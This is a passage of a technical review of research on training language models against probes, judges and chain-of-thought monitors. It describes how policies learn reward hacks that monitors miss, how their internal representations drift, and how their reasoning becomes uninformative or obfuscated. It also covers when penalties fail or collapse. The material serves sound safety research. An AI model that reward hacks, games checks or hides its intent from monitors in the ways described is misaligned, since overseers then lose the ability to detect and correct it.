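Both results appeared on Waterbirds. The average activations for land and water backgrounds stayed apart under the penalty on g. They merged within each type of bird under the penalty on g · a, with the direction updated during training, and at the last layer even a refitted nonlinear probe failed. Erasure wasn't always complete. In one analysis of DINOv2 under this penalty, a probe using the original direction fell to near chance, but refitted probes still reached an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.98. In ResNet-50, another image network,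 the background stayed linearly readable throughout.

Blocking the gradient through a prevents this kind of erasure. When the team let a growing share of that gradient through, the original probe suddenly failed once the share passed a threshold, which was lower with stronger penalties.

Erasing a concept isn't always desirable. A language model must recognize a harmful request before it can refuse it, so a developer may want the model to keep the concept of harm but stop producing harmful answers.

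### The concept survives as a product

Let s be 1 for a cheating output and −1 for an honest one. Let c be an unrelated feature that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the layer holds the two numbers (c, s · c), the four possible cases are:

| Output | First number | Second number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheating | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Honest | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Honest | −1 | 1 | −1 |

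Each number equals 1 in half the cases in both groups, so neither alone gives any information about cheating. Every weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but their product identifies cheating perfectly.

Later layers can use this code. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so two such units can compute an absolute value. If the two numbers are p and q, |p + q| − |p − q| is 2 for every cheating output and −2 for every honest one, so four ReLU units are enough to make the concept linearly readable again.

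Linear erasure leaves such a code untouched. *LEACE* (2023), the standard method, makes the smallest edit to the activations that removes their covariance with the concept. If every example has a label z, the edit is

x′ = x − Cov(x, z)/Var(z) · (z − average of z),

which gives the two groups the same average. In the table above the averages are already equal, so x′ = x.

Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at block 9 of DINOv2 while the whole network kept training. On the edited activations, the original probe detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. The average activations for land and water backgrounds were equal, but the two groups spread out in different directions, which a quadratic function of the activations can detect. A nonlinear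 probe given only the two directions of greatest variation reached 0.84.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the AUROC can be 0.59 after linear erasure because equal average scores for honest and cheating outputs don't force it to 0.5. For example, if all honest outputs score 0, a quarter of cheating outputs score −3, and the other cheating outputs score 1, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.75.

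To find out when training comes to rely on a product code, Fel and colleagues built a small network with one ReLU block below the projection and one above it. They refitted the projection every K steps so that it followed the unwanted feature. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it. They then deleted the feature once more and measured what remained:

| Refit interval | Variance in the feature that a linear probe explains | Accuracy after a new deletion |
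|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 90–93% | about 0.50 |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 1.4% | 0.80 |

With infrequent refits of the probe, the feature returned in linear form, and deleting it again also removed some of the core features. When refits were frequent, the linear form didn't have time to return. The network switched to a product code, which a nonlinear probe could decode almost perfectly, and the deletion stopped having an effect. The code develops slowly because it is useless until the block above can decode it, and that block can't learn much about decoding it until the code is strong.

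These results come from a single run. In another version with five runs, the network switched to the product code within 600 to 800 steps even though K was 20. The safe interval therefore depends on the network and the length of training, and developers can't take it directly from these figures.

### Evidence from language models

The language model experiments show little sign of the product code, a worrying possibility for methods that refit a probe after every update. After training against harmfulness, nonlinear probes had an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than refitted linear ones. The gap was about the same in a model trained without the harm penalty.

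Moving an old probe to another layer is less promising. The penalty in those experiments acted on layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, because its gradient passes through all the earlier layers.

Fel and colleagues also trained OLMo 3 7B on preference data while penalizing reliance on a sycophancy direction. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but that of a refitted linear probe stayed at 1. This was an easy test because the sycophantic replies came from templates such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake", so a probe could succeed by recognizing an apology.

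The same method reduced sycophancy in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, but the monitoring results come from one run of the smallest model. The largest policy tested for monitoring in these studies is Qwen3-14B, and refitted probes could still read its honesty. Fel and colleagues leave open whether these results hold for frontier models and longer training.

### What refitting can't do

Refitting a probe requires labels that don't come from the monitor. Suppose the policy cheats 100 times and the old probe detects 60 of those cases. If the developer uses the old probe's classifications as labels, the new probe trains on 40 cheating outputs labeled "honest" and may well repeat the old probe's mistakes.

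One method restores a probe without new labels. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and fitting a map between pairs of old and new activations restored their performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the drift. Such a map only lets the old probe detect what it could detect before. It won't help if the probe never recognized a certain kind of cheating or if the model has stopped representing the concept.

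Labels for one kind of behavior may not cover another. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, probes fitted on cases where someone had instructed the model to lie had an AUROC of 0.99 on new cases of that kind, but only 0.73 on MASK, where the prompt pressures the model to contradict its own beliefs. This gap existed before any training against probes, so refitting on the original examples wouldn't have fixed it.

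A successful refit also shows only that a concept is readable, not that the model uses it. In the small ReLU network, a nonlinear probe explained about 94% of the variance in the unwanted feature before any training, even after the team had deleted the feature's linear direction, because random weights had already mixed the features into products. When the team removed the block above the projection, the trained network still contained the code, but its accuracy fell to 0.50 because the linear head couldn't decode it.

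When asked for a bomb tutorial, a language model trained against a harmfulness probe interpreted "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish and wrote a recipe. A refitted probe gave the whole answer a low harmfulness score but scored the word "bomb" highest. The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that merely reacts to the word would give the same result.

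A researcher has to change something and watch the behavior to find out whether a model uses a concept. In the ReLU network, accuracy stayed at 0.80 after a new deletion, well above the maximum of 0.652 possible without the feature, so the network must still have been using it. For a real policy, nobody knows what score is possible without cheating, so a developer has to rely on held-out checks such as hidden tests.

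## Why some monitors fail once they set a penalty

Hidden tests of this kind showed Wong and colleagues what happens when a monitor's verdict lowers the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to answer without a chain of thought. They ran each condition with ten seeds, which set the random numbers and the order of the training data. In all three of their tasks, the policy learned to cheat without any prompt or extra training that encouraged it:

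| Task | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The policy can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical questions | 1 for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that matches the patient's suggestion | Half of the suggestions are wrong |
| Short biographies | Accuracy, writing quality and detail, with double weight on detail | Invented facts raise the detail score |

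Most experiments use the programming task, with 400 updates of 256 responses each. The standard probe is a small network that reads layer 22 of 36 and combines information from all the tokens of a response. The team trained it on examples of deception and sycophancy from unrelated datasets. The standard judge is Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, with a prompt that describes reward hacking in general but doesn't mention the loophole. A flagged response loses 3 points, the same number it would earn for passing the tests.

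The team counted a run as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if correct answers fell below half their starting rate. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems hacked. With the probe or the judge as a penalty, most runs still hacked. The team then closed the loophole and measured how many test problems the policies could solve. Policies trained against the judge solved slightly more than the starting model, and policies trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than policies trained without a loophole.

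### What happens first under a probe penalty

A policy can evade a probe by writing text that the probe already misclassifies or by changing how it represents the same text internally. To separate these effects, the team ran each response through both the starting model and the trained policy. The probe's score on the starting model's activations measures the effect of the text alone. The difference between that score and the probe's score on the trained policy's activations is the representation drift.

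For example, the probe flags anything above 0.48. It misses a hacked program that scores 0.40 on the starting model, an error it already made before training. If the same program scores 0.10 on the trained policy, its drift is −0.30.

In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to hack in ways that the probe already missed. The representations shifted only after hacking had become the dominant behavior. Someone who tested only at the end of training would find both effects and could easily conclude that the shift had enabled the hacking.

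The average drift was −0.24. It was strongest at the layer the probe read, weaker at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, while scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. Fel and colleagues found a broader change with gradients through the score, where probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. With an ordinary penalty, a developer might therefore avoid the drift by reading another layer, but a probe there could still misjudge the same text.

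A judge reads only text, so only the text can mislead it. In the three runs examined, the standard judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. It tended to miss hacks that came with reassuring explanations, and text explaining the code became more common, appearing after 29% of hacked programs compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. Each such feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, mostly below 0.1, so no single feature explains the decline. Three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34% of their accuracy on the same runs.

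### Monitors with random errors

A policy can learn to exploit a monitor's errors only if they follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers (programs that check answers and supply the reward), calls an error random if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, it doesn't depend on the question or the response. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format, so a policy can learn to trigger it.

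Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with purely random errors by flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the real probe and judge at both suppressing hacking and improving performance, even where the real monitor was equally or more accurate before training. Developers couldn't use such monitors in practice because they require the true labels, but the results show how much the pattern of errors matters.

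The team explains the results partly by comparing the average reward for hacking with the average reward for trying to solve the problem. A successful hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 if the monitor flags it. With a 90% accurate monitor, its average reward is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

When hacking typically breaks out, the policy can solve about 35% of the problems. An honest attempt therefore earns 0.5 for compiling and an average of 1.05 for passing the tests. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of attempts, that costs 0.3 on average, so trying earns

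0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25.

The same calculation works for any monitor. Let s be the share of problems the policy can solve and w the size of the penalty. Let J be the share of hacks that the monitor flags minus the share of other responses that it flags. Then

lead of trying over hacking = w · J − 3(1 − s).

The quantity J is known as Youden's index, and *Checking the Checkers* shows that the same index scales the training signal from a verifier with random errors. With the detection rates that the team measured before training, s = 0.35 and w = 3, the formula gives:

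| Monitor in the programming task | Hacks flagged | Other responses flagged | J | Lead of trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Standard judge | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| Standard probe | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | −0.71 |

Under the standard probe, hacking therefore earned more reward than trying even before the policy had learned any evasion. But these starting incentives can't explain why the simulated monitors did so well. Based on incentives alone, the 70% accurate monitor should have done much worse than the judge and about as well as the probe, yet it matched or beat both.

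The likely explanation is that J stays constant when errors are random and falls when they are systematic. If the policy moves toward hacks that the judge flags only 30% of the time, J drops from 0.64 to about 0.27, and hacking leads by 1.15 points. Hacking still leads in this calculation with the 70% accurate monitor, so that monitor's result may be better evidence of how badly the real monitors did.

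*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that a verifier's systematic errors can slow training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on which property of the answer triggers the error. Developers can't use the verifier's overall error rate to predict which of these will happen.

### Accuracy before training

Before training, the standard judge and another language model, GLM 5.1, were almost equally accurate on programs from the programming task (85.7% and 85.2%), and each caught 67% of the hacks. Yet policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for policies trained against the standard judge. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped the standard judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

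Better training data gave the probe a much higher score before training but only narrow protection against drift. Wong and colleagues fitted an in-domain probe to outputs from three policies that had already learned to hack, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98. When they repeated those three training runs with the probe as a penalty, no hacking emerged and drift was zero.

In seven runs with new seeds, the same probe again suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the standard probe. The task and the loophole hadn't changed, and the seed mainly affects the order of the problems. A probe may therefore need to match the course of a particular run very closely to avoid drift. To get such a probe, a developer would have to let a policy learn the hack, label its outputs and train again from the start, which the team considers too expensive for most production training.

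Hacks that emerge in training can also differ from the examples used to prepare a monitor. In the biography task, the probe caught 68% of hacks in its offline test but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking emerged during training. Zhou and Tao describe a related finding from *Do prompt-elicited trajectories reflect training-time reward hacking?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that monitors trained on prompted hacks may miss hacking that reinforcement learning produces. This is a concern for any probe trained on prompted hacking attempts, including the one in HACKTRACE.

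### The strength of the penalty

With half the standard penalty (w = 1.5), hacking in the programming task would earn more than trying even if the monitor were perfect, at 2 points versus 1.55. Consistent with this, light or rare penalties didn't reduce hacking at all in the experiments. The policy took the penalties and didn't learn to evade the monitor.

Stronger penalties worked better, but they also put more pressure on the monitor. The team measured a monitor's share of the reward by dividing the size of its average penalty in the first 20 updates by the rest of the reward. Hacking was less likely in runs where the monitor had a larger share (a correlation of −0.65). With probes, a larger share was also weakly associated with more negative drift (a correlation of −0.24).

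The strongest setting doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so nearly every response lost some reward. Four in ten of these runs collapsed into useless answers. Late in one such run, almost everything the monitor flagged was a false positive. An honest but incorrect program with a probe score of 0.5 would lose 3 points, while a program that did nothing and scored close to zero would lose almost none. When most responses to a problem earn a negative reward, training reinforces the useless program. The drift in runs that collapsed against a probe averaged −0.62, the largest in the study.

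Screening drops flagged responses from the update instead of penalizing them. It eliminated representation drift when used with probes, but did not remove hacks that the probe already missed. It gave no benefit with judges.

Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten runs. The team doesn't count a program as a hack if it replaces the test function but also solves the problem, because it would have passed the real tests anyway. Screening left these programs in the update, along with failed attempts to hack, and training kept reinforcing the habit of replacing the function. Screening stops the policy from learning that hacks are better than other answers, but it doesn't teach the policy that they are worse, as a penalty does.

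One run shows that a penalty can damage a probe even when the policy never hacks. The team lowered the probe's threshold so far that it flagged about 60% of responses early in training. No hacking appeared, so every flag was a false alarm. Over 400 updates the flags fell almost to zero, with a drift of about −0.2, so the probe had become more accurate on the policy's own responses. But when the team tested it on hacks from other runs, it caught only 48% of them, down from 89%. A developer watching this run would have seen no hacking and, by the end, almost no flags, and would have had no warning that the probe had become much worse at detecting future hacks.

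### Easier problems and better designs

Easier problems raise s, so a weaker monitor can make an honest attempt the better choice. At the standard penalty, J must exceed 0.80 on the hard dataset, where the policy starts out able to solve 20% of the problems, but only 0.51 on the easy dataset, where it starts at 49%. The required J may differ more between individual problems, because each update compares responses to the same problem. If the policy can't solve a problem at all, J would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

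Easier problems also reduced hacking in runs without a monitor. On the easy dataset, only 60% of these runs hacked, compared with all of them on the hard one, and hacking began about 70 updates later. The formula can't explain this, because J is zero without a monitor and hacking always gets more reward. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers suppress hacking. When most honest answers already pass, a hack scores only slightly above the group's average, so training reinforces it only weakly. Doubling training to 800 updates barely changed the results, which suggests that the easy problems didn't merely delay hacking.

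The team then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, screened instead of penalizing when they used a probe, and chose more capable judges. The changes in hacking, compared with unmonitored training, were:

| Task and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 percentage points |
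| Medical questions, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level seen in training without a loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The probe was still a poor classifier, with an AUROC of 0.65. It flagged 18% of hacks and 10% of other answers at its original threshold, and 75% and 48% at the improved one. J, the difference between these two rates, rose from 0.08 to 0.27. But accuracy fell from 62% to 61%, so a developer who compared the thresholds by accuracy would have had no reason to choose the better one.

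These improvements had limits on the biography task. Screening and easier problems made the probe slightly worse, so lessons from programming don't always carry over. The improved judge stopped the hacking as the team defined it, but sources supported only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies. This was better than the 23% before training and the 11% after unmonitored training, but well below the 49% after training with detail at its normal weight.

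The overall score, which weights accuracy, quality and detail equally, was also misleading here. The unmonitored policy scored 1.46 despite inventing most of its facts, while the policy with the improved judge scored 1.25.

### Why Goodfire's probes held up better

These results seem to conflict with those of Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, whose original probes mostly survived when their scores served only as a reward. The two experiments on reward hacking differ in several ways:

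| | Wong and colleagues, programming | Fel and colleagues, Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Probe | Nonlinear, combines all tokens, fitted to unrelated examples | Linear, fitted to the starting model's own file-opening calls, or a difference of means |
| Length | 400 updates of 256 responses | 150 updates of 512 responses |
| Penalty | 3 points for a flagged response, with a maximum reward of 3.5 | 0.4 points per standard deviation above the group's average, with a maximum reward of 1 |
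| Honest alternative | Hard to learn | Easy to learn and as profitable as cheating |
| Test of the original probe | Change in its score on the trained policy's activations | Balanced accuracy on attempts by the starting model |

Training length and initial penalty size do not differ enough between the programming and Countdown runs to be an obvious explanation. The programming runs used about 102,000 responses and the Countdown runs about 77,000. A flagged program lost 3 of a possible 3.5 points, and a Countdown attempt two standard deviations above average lost a similar share, 0.8 of a possible 1.

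How long the penalty stayed active may matter more. In Countdown, peeking almost disappeared early and the penalty weakened, so the policy soon had little to gain from a lower score. In most of the programming runs, the policy went on hacking and the penalty kept favoring responses with lower scores. The run with the very low threshold fits this explanation, since false alarms kept the penalty active without any hacking. The in-domain probe on new seeds fits less well, because the drift was large even though hacking stayed suppressed.

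The KL penalty may also have contributed. Wong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001. In Goodfire's harmfulness experiments, where the original probe also survived being used as a reward, the KL terms were weighted 4 and 16. These coefficients multiply different quantities, so they aren't directly comparable, but Goodfire's policies probably stayed closer to their starting point.

The two teams also used different measures, so a drift of −0.24 and a balanced accuracy of 0.87 could in principle describe the same probe. The drift doesn't show whether the scores of honest programs fell as well. If they did, a new threshold could repair the monitor.

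### Equal scores with very different behavior

Zhou and Tao tested more directly whether a low monitor score means good behavior. Each of their programming problems had one visible test and two hidden ones, and a program counted as a hack if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. They used a monitor in training only if it could distinguish hacked programs from honest ones in an offline test on 256 examples. Three monitors passed, and a language model judge failed with an AUROC of 0.505.

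One of these was the probe whose score stayed close to zero while the policy cheated. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the policy had settled on its final program. They cut off the reasoning at some point, had the policy answer immediately four times, and measured the share of answers that matched its final program. One monitor made cuts at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the reasoning, joined the five shares into a curve, and took the curve's average height. For instance, shares of 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 would give a score of about 0.36. The other monitor used only the cut at 25%. Early commitment is suspicious in this task because the policy can copy the expected answer from the visible test before doing any reasoning.

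After 120 updates, the results were:

| Monitor in the reward | AUROC before training | Median score in training or at the end | Hacking rate in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.775 | About 0.000000001 throughout | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Commitment, five cuts | 0.751 | 0 in every run | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Commitment, one cut | 0.732 | 0 in every run | 93%, 13%, 9% |

The six runs with a commitment monitor all ended with a median score of exactly zero, but their hacking rates ranged from 9% to 94%. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their seed. Average scores were no better a guide to hacking. With one cut, the run that hacked most had an average of 0.02, while the two that hacked least had 0.13 and 0.15.

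In the runs that hacked, the reasoning tended to open with generic planning, and the hard-coded answer had moved past the point where the monitor took its measurement. The penalty made this easy because it applied only to responses that committed earlier than the average for the same problem. If all eight responses in a group committed late, none was penalized.

The probe failed because the software read it at the wrong position during training, so these three runs had virtually no monitor. Comparing the probe's scores for known hacks and known honest programs at the position used in training would have exposed the mistake before the first update.

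Reading the probe at the correct position afterwards didn't separate good runs from bad ones either. Its average score was 0.25 in a run with 88% hacking and 0.54 in a run with 16%.

Three runs per monitor are enough to show that the same score can accompany very different behavior, but too few to show how often each outcome occurs or which monitor is better. Even if one monitor had prevented widespread hacking in all three runs and another in none, a standard significance test would give p = 0.1. The better runs might also have deteriorated later, since in one of the others hacking did not become widespread until update 96. All runs used a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001).

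### Why the hidden tests were needed

The reward was misleading in these runs. In the monitored runs where hacking took over, 91 to 98% of programs passed the visible test, compared with 44 to 58% in the better runs. Of the programs that passed it, at most 3% also passed the hidden tests in the hacking runs, compared with 70 to 79% in the better runs. The monitor's suspicion score was similarly low in all these runs, so a developer who relied only on that score and the reward would have kept the policies that cheated most.

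*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer generally cannot detect the wrong answers a fixed verifier accepts using only what they can observe during training. If a verifier gives the same reward to a correct program and a sham one, collecting more rewards from it won't distinguish them. The additional information has to come from auditing outputs for correctness. Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training signal. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers, even when they audited only some of the outputs.

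Once developers use an audit to correct the reward, it is no longer a held-out check, so they need separate tests to evaluate the result. Hidden tests can also miss hard-coding. Zhou and Tao's experiments used only two per problem, so a program that hard-codes enough cases could pass both and count as honest.

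## Chain-of-thought monitors and rewards on the output

For the many tasks without hidden tests, a model's chain of thought may be the best evidence of how it reached its answer. But a reward that depends only on the answer also changes the chain of thought, because the policy generates both with the same weights. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is therefore not necessarily safe, even if its verdicts never enter the reward.

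In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) treat the chain of thought as an internal representation of the policy, like the activations that a probe reads, but in ordinary language. Training shapes the reasoning to help produce high-reward answers. A monitor uses the same text for another purpose, such as predicting whether the policy is cheating, and an ordinary reward gives the policy no incentive to keep information that only the monitor needs.

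### How a reward on the answer reaches the reasoning

Let q be the prompt, c the reasoning and o the answer. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a common form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on q and o. Each attempt has an advantage A, which is its reward minus the average for the same prompt. The update multiplies A by the gradient for the whole text:

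A · [∇log π(c|q) + ∇log π(o|c, q)].

The left-hand term makes reasoning more likely if a well-rewarded answer followed it, even though the reward is computed from the answer alone. Suppose a cheating policy starts half of its attempts with candid reasoning and half with reasoning that doesn't mention the cheating. A judge that reads only the answers passes 40% of those that follow candid reasoning and 60% of the others, perhaps because after candid reasoning the comments in the code also tend to reveal the cheating. In a simple version of the update, each step lowers the log-odds of candid reasoning by 0.2, the difference in average reward. After 20 steps the odds have fallen from 1 to e^−4, so fewer than 2% of attempts start with candid reasoning, but the policy cheats as often as before.

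The right-hand term involves only the answer, but it changes weights that also produce the reasoning. A policy that learns to leave admissions out of its answers may start to leave them out of its reasoning too, an effect known as spillover. Yan and Hewitt cite Drori and colleagues' *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025) on this danger. They also cite Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that obfuscation learned from rewards on outputs can generalize to unseen tasks.

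Direct pressure on the chain of thought has been studied for longer. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained models against a monitor that read their reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that under enough pressure the models learned to hide their intent in their reasoning and kept reward hacking.

People can also put pressure on the reasoning unintentionally. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that if human raters see the reasoning, it may influence which answer they prefer. A reward model then learns those preferences, even if it later reads only answers. Developers who use a monitor to find loopholes and fix them between training runs may gradually select for models whose reasoning doesn't reveal their hacks.

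A penalty on the length of a model's reasoning can remove what a monitor needs, even though the penalty doesn't depend on the reasoning's content. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. They scored its reasoning on two scales from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same answer. A language model rates each from 0 to 4, and the combined score is the square root of their product. On difficult science questions, 200 steps of training lowered the average combined score modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48.

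### Training on the wrong reward, with no monitor involved

Yan and Hewitt tested whether a faulty reward on the answer is enough by itself to make reasoning uninformative. For each task they wrote one reward that matches the instructions and one that contradicts them:

| Task | Instruction | True reward is highest when | Misspecified reward is highest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | The answer is within the limit | The answer exceeds the limit |
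| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | The model scores two equally good responses 50–50 | The model gives about 90% to the response from Gemini, Google's model |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | The program passes all ten tests | The program passes some tests and fails others |

Three models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, were each trained on each reward with three seeds. The models trained on the true reward served as controls. Both models in a pair received the same prompts, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by spotting a hint in the prompt. The main monitor, a language model called gpt-5.6-luna, read the stated instruction, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, and decided whether the policy was pursuing some other goal.

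The models trained on the misspecified rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks.

In the length task, some answers were three times as long as the limit, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. In some runs of the coding task, the two gpt-oss models drafted the program in their reasoning, where the monitor could find the bug, but in others the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

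A stronger monitor helped only where the reasoning contained something to detect. gpt-5.6-luna recognized more buggy programs than the older gpt-4.1-mini, and more topic lists that were too long for the word limit. It did essentially no better in the judging task.

To measure how much information the reasoning carried, the researchers gave it to the untrained base model and had that model write the answer. They had set each word limit so that about 10% of the base model's ordinary answers would exceed it. With reasoning from the hacking models, 85 to 93% of the base model's answers exceeded the limit. The reasoning therefore contained enough to produce the hack, probably as long lists of topics, but the monitor usually failed to detect the hack. Coverage is also limited as a measure, because reasoning can be sufficient to reproduce an answer without revealing that the answer breaks the rules.

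The conflict between the reward and the instruction doesn't explain the monitor's failure. When the team removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor did worse on two models. It did better on gpt-oss-120b, which then listed more topics in its reasoning.

The misspecified rewards are unusual. A weak test suite normally rewards correct programs along with some incorrect ones, but here a correct program earned nothing, so the policy had to learn to write bugs. With access to the answer, these hacks would also be easy to detect by counting words. The experiment shows that reasoning can stay uninformative without any pressure to hide, but it doesn't show how often this happens under more realistic rewards.

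### Scoring yes-or-no verdicts

Yan and Hewitt summarize each monitor with a measure called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. In the simpler version, the monitor has to tell which reward a model was trained on:

reward-intent g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

TPR is the share of the misaligned model's outputs that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of the control model's outputs that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

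The second version asks about individual hacks. Since the control model sometimes produces a faulty program too, the monitor doesn't have to flag every hack to get full marks. If h₁ and h₀ are the hack rates of the misaligned and control models, the share of hacks that the misspecified reward accounts for is (h₁ − h₀)/h₁. The score is

intervention g-mean² = min(1, share of hacks flagged ÷ share accounted for) × √(TNR₁ · TNR₀),

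where TNR₁ covers the misaligned model's honest outputs and TNR₀ covers the control model's outputs.

For gpt-oss-20b in the coding task, h₁ = 0.67 and h₀ = 0.15, so the misspecified reward accounts for 0.52/0.67 = 78% of the hacks. Suppose a monitor flags 30% of hacks and leaves unflagged 90% of the misaligned model's honest outputs and 98% of the control model's. Its score is 0.30/0.78 × √(0.90 × 0.98) = 0.36.

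The actual averages were 0.13 for intervention and 0.17 for reward intent. The monitor's rare alarms carried some information, even though a coin flip would score higher on the reward-intent measure (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Multiplying TPR by TNR is unfair to a cautious monitor. A TPR of 0.18 and a TNR of 0.95 give a score of 0.17, but Youden's index (TPR + TNR − 1) is 0.13, compared with zero for a coin flip.

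The intervention score can also depend on very few outputs. For Nemotron in the length task, the intervention score was 0.08, while the reward-intent score was 0.31. Nemotron exceeded the limit almost every time, so TNR₁ was calculated from only a few answers.

### Putting the reward into the prompt

The policies mostly reasoned about their instructions, so Yan and Hewitt tried adding a description of the reward to those instructions. They call the method reward description training. It doesn't require the developer to know in advance what is wrong with the reward:

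1. During an ordinary training run, save answers to 50 held-out prompts every ten steps, along with their rewards.
2. Pick the five prompts with the most varied rewards, and have a language model propose eight descriptions of what the reward favors.
3. Put each description into the untrained model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Train again from the start, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. Compute every update as if the description had been absent, so that the model learns to write it out unprompted.

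Including the description in every attempt didn't work in early experiments. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the reward, whether the attempt scored well or badly, so training had no contrast to learn from.

For Nemotron's length task, the chosen description was: "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit." After the second training run, the models' reasoning contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. On average, the intervention score rose by 0.24 and the reward-intent score by 0.42, or 24 and 42 points on a scale of 100. By task, the averages over the three models were:

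| Task | Hack rate, before → after | Intervention g-mean² | Reward-intent g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |

The two coding scores differ so much because of how the team defined a hack. A program written to fail some tests counts as honest if it fails all of them, so a monitor that correctly detects the intention from the reasoning loses points on the intervention measure.

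In the judging task, some of the new alarms were false. The control models had learned to give equal scores, and their reasoning now described this as aiming for a tie regardless of quality. The monitor also flagged this reasoning as suspicious.

The method makes hacking visible but hardly reduces it. Only gpt-oss-120b in the length task hacked much less afterwards, in 45% of its answers instead of all of them. The method also trains a second model on a reward that the developer may by then know is wrong. A description such as "favors the response authored by Gemini" is already a good reason to stop and fix the reward, so for many developers, reading the descriptions may be more useful than the second training run.

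The descriptions can be wrong, though. According to the chosen descriptions for two of the three control models in the coding task, the reward favored familiar-looking programs over correct but unusual ones, but it only ran the tests. A developer who relied on those descriptions would have looked for a flaw that didn't exist.

### Hidden reasoning and missing reasoning

A model's reasoning may not reveal a hack because training has removed or disguised signs of it that the model would otherwise have written, or because the model never needed to write about it. A monitor cannot tell these two cases apart. The second explanation is more likely in the experiments by Yan and Hewitt, because no monitor's verdict entered the reward and so nothing favored concealment as such.

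Anwar and colleagues studied the first case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass the visible tests of programming problems while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. The resulting policy hacked in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. They then tried to undo the damage by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the answer, without using any monitor's verdict. For attempt i, the reward is

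[log π(oᵢ|q, cᵢ) − log(average over k of π(oᵢ|q, cₖ))] / length of oᵢ,

where k runs over all attempts at the same prompt. Suppose there are two attempts with one-token answers. If the first answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other attempt's, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the answer is equally likely after either, the reward is zero. The average of this quantity estimates the mutual information between reasoning and answer, given the prompt.

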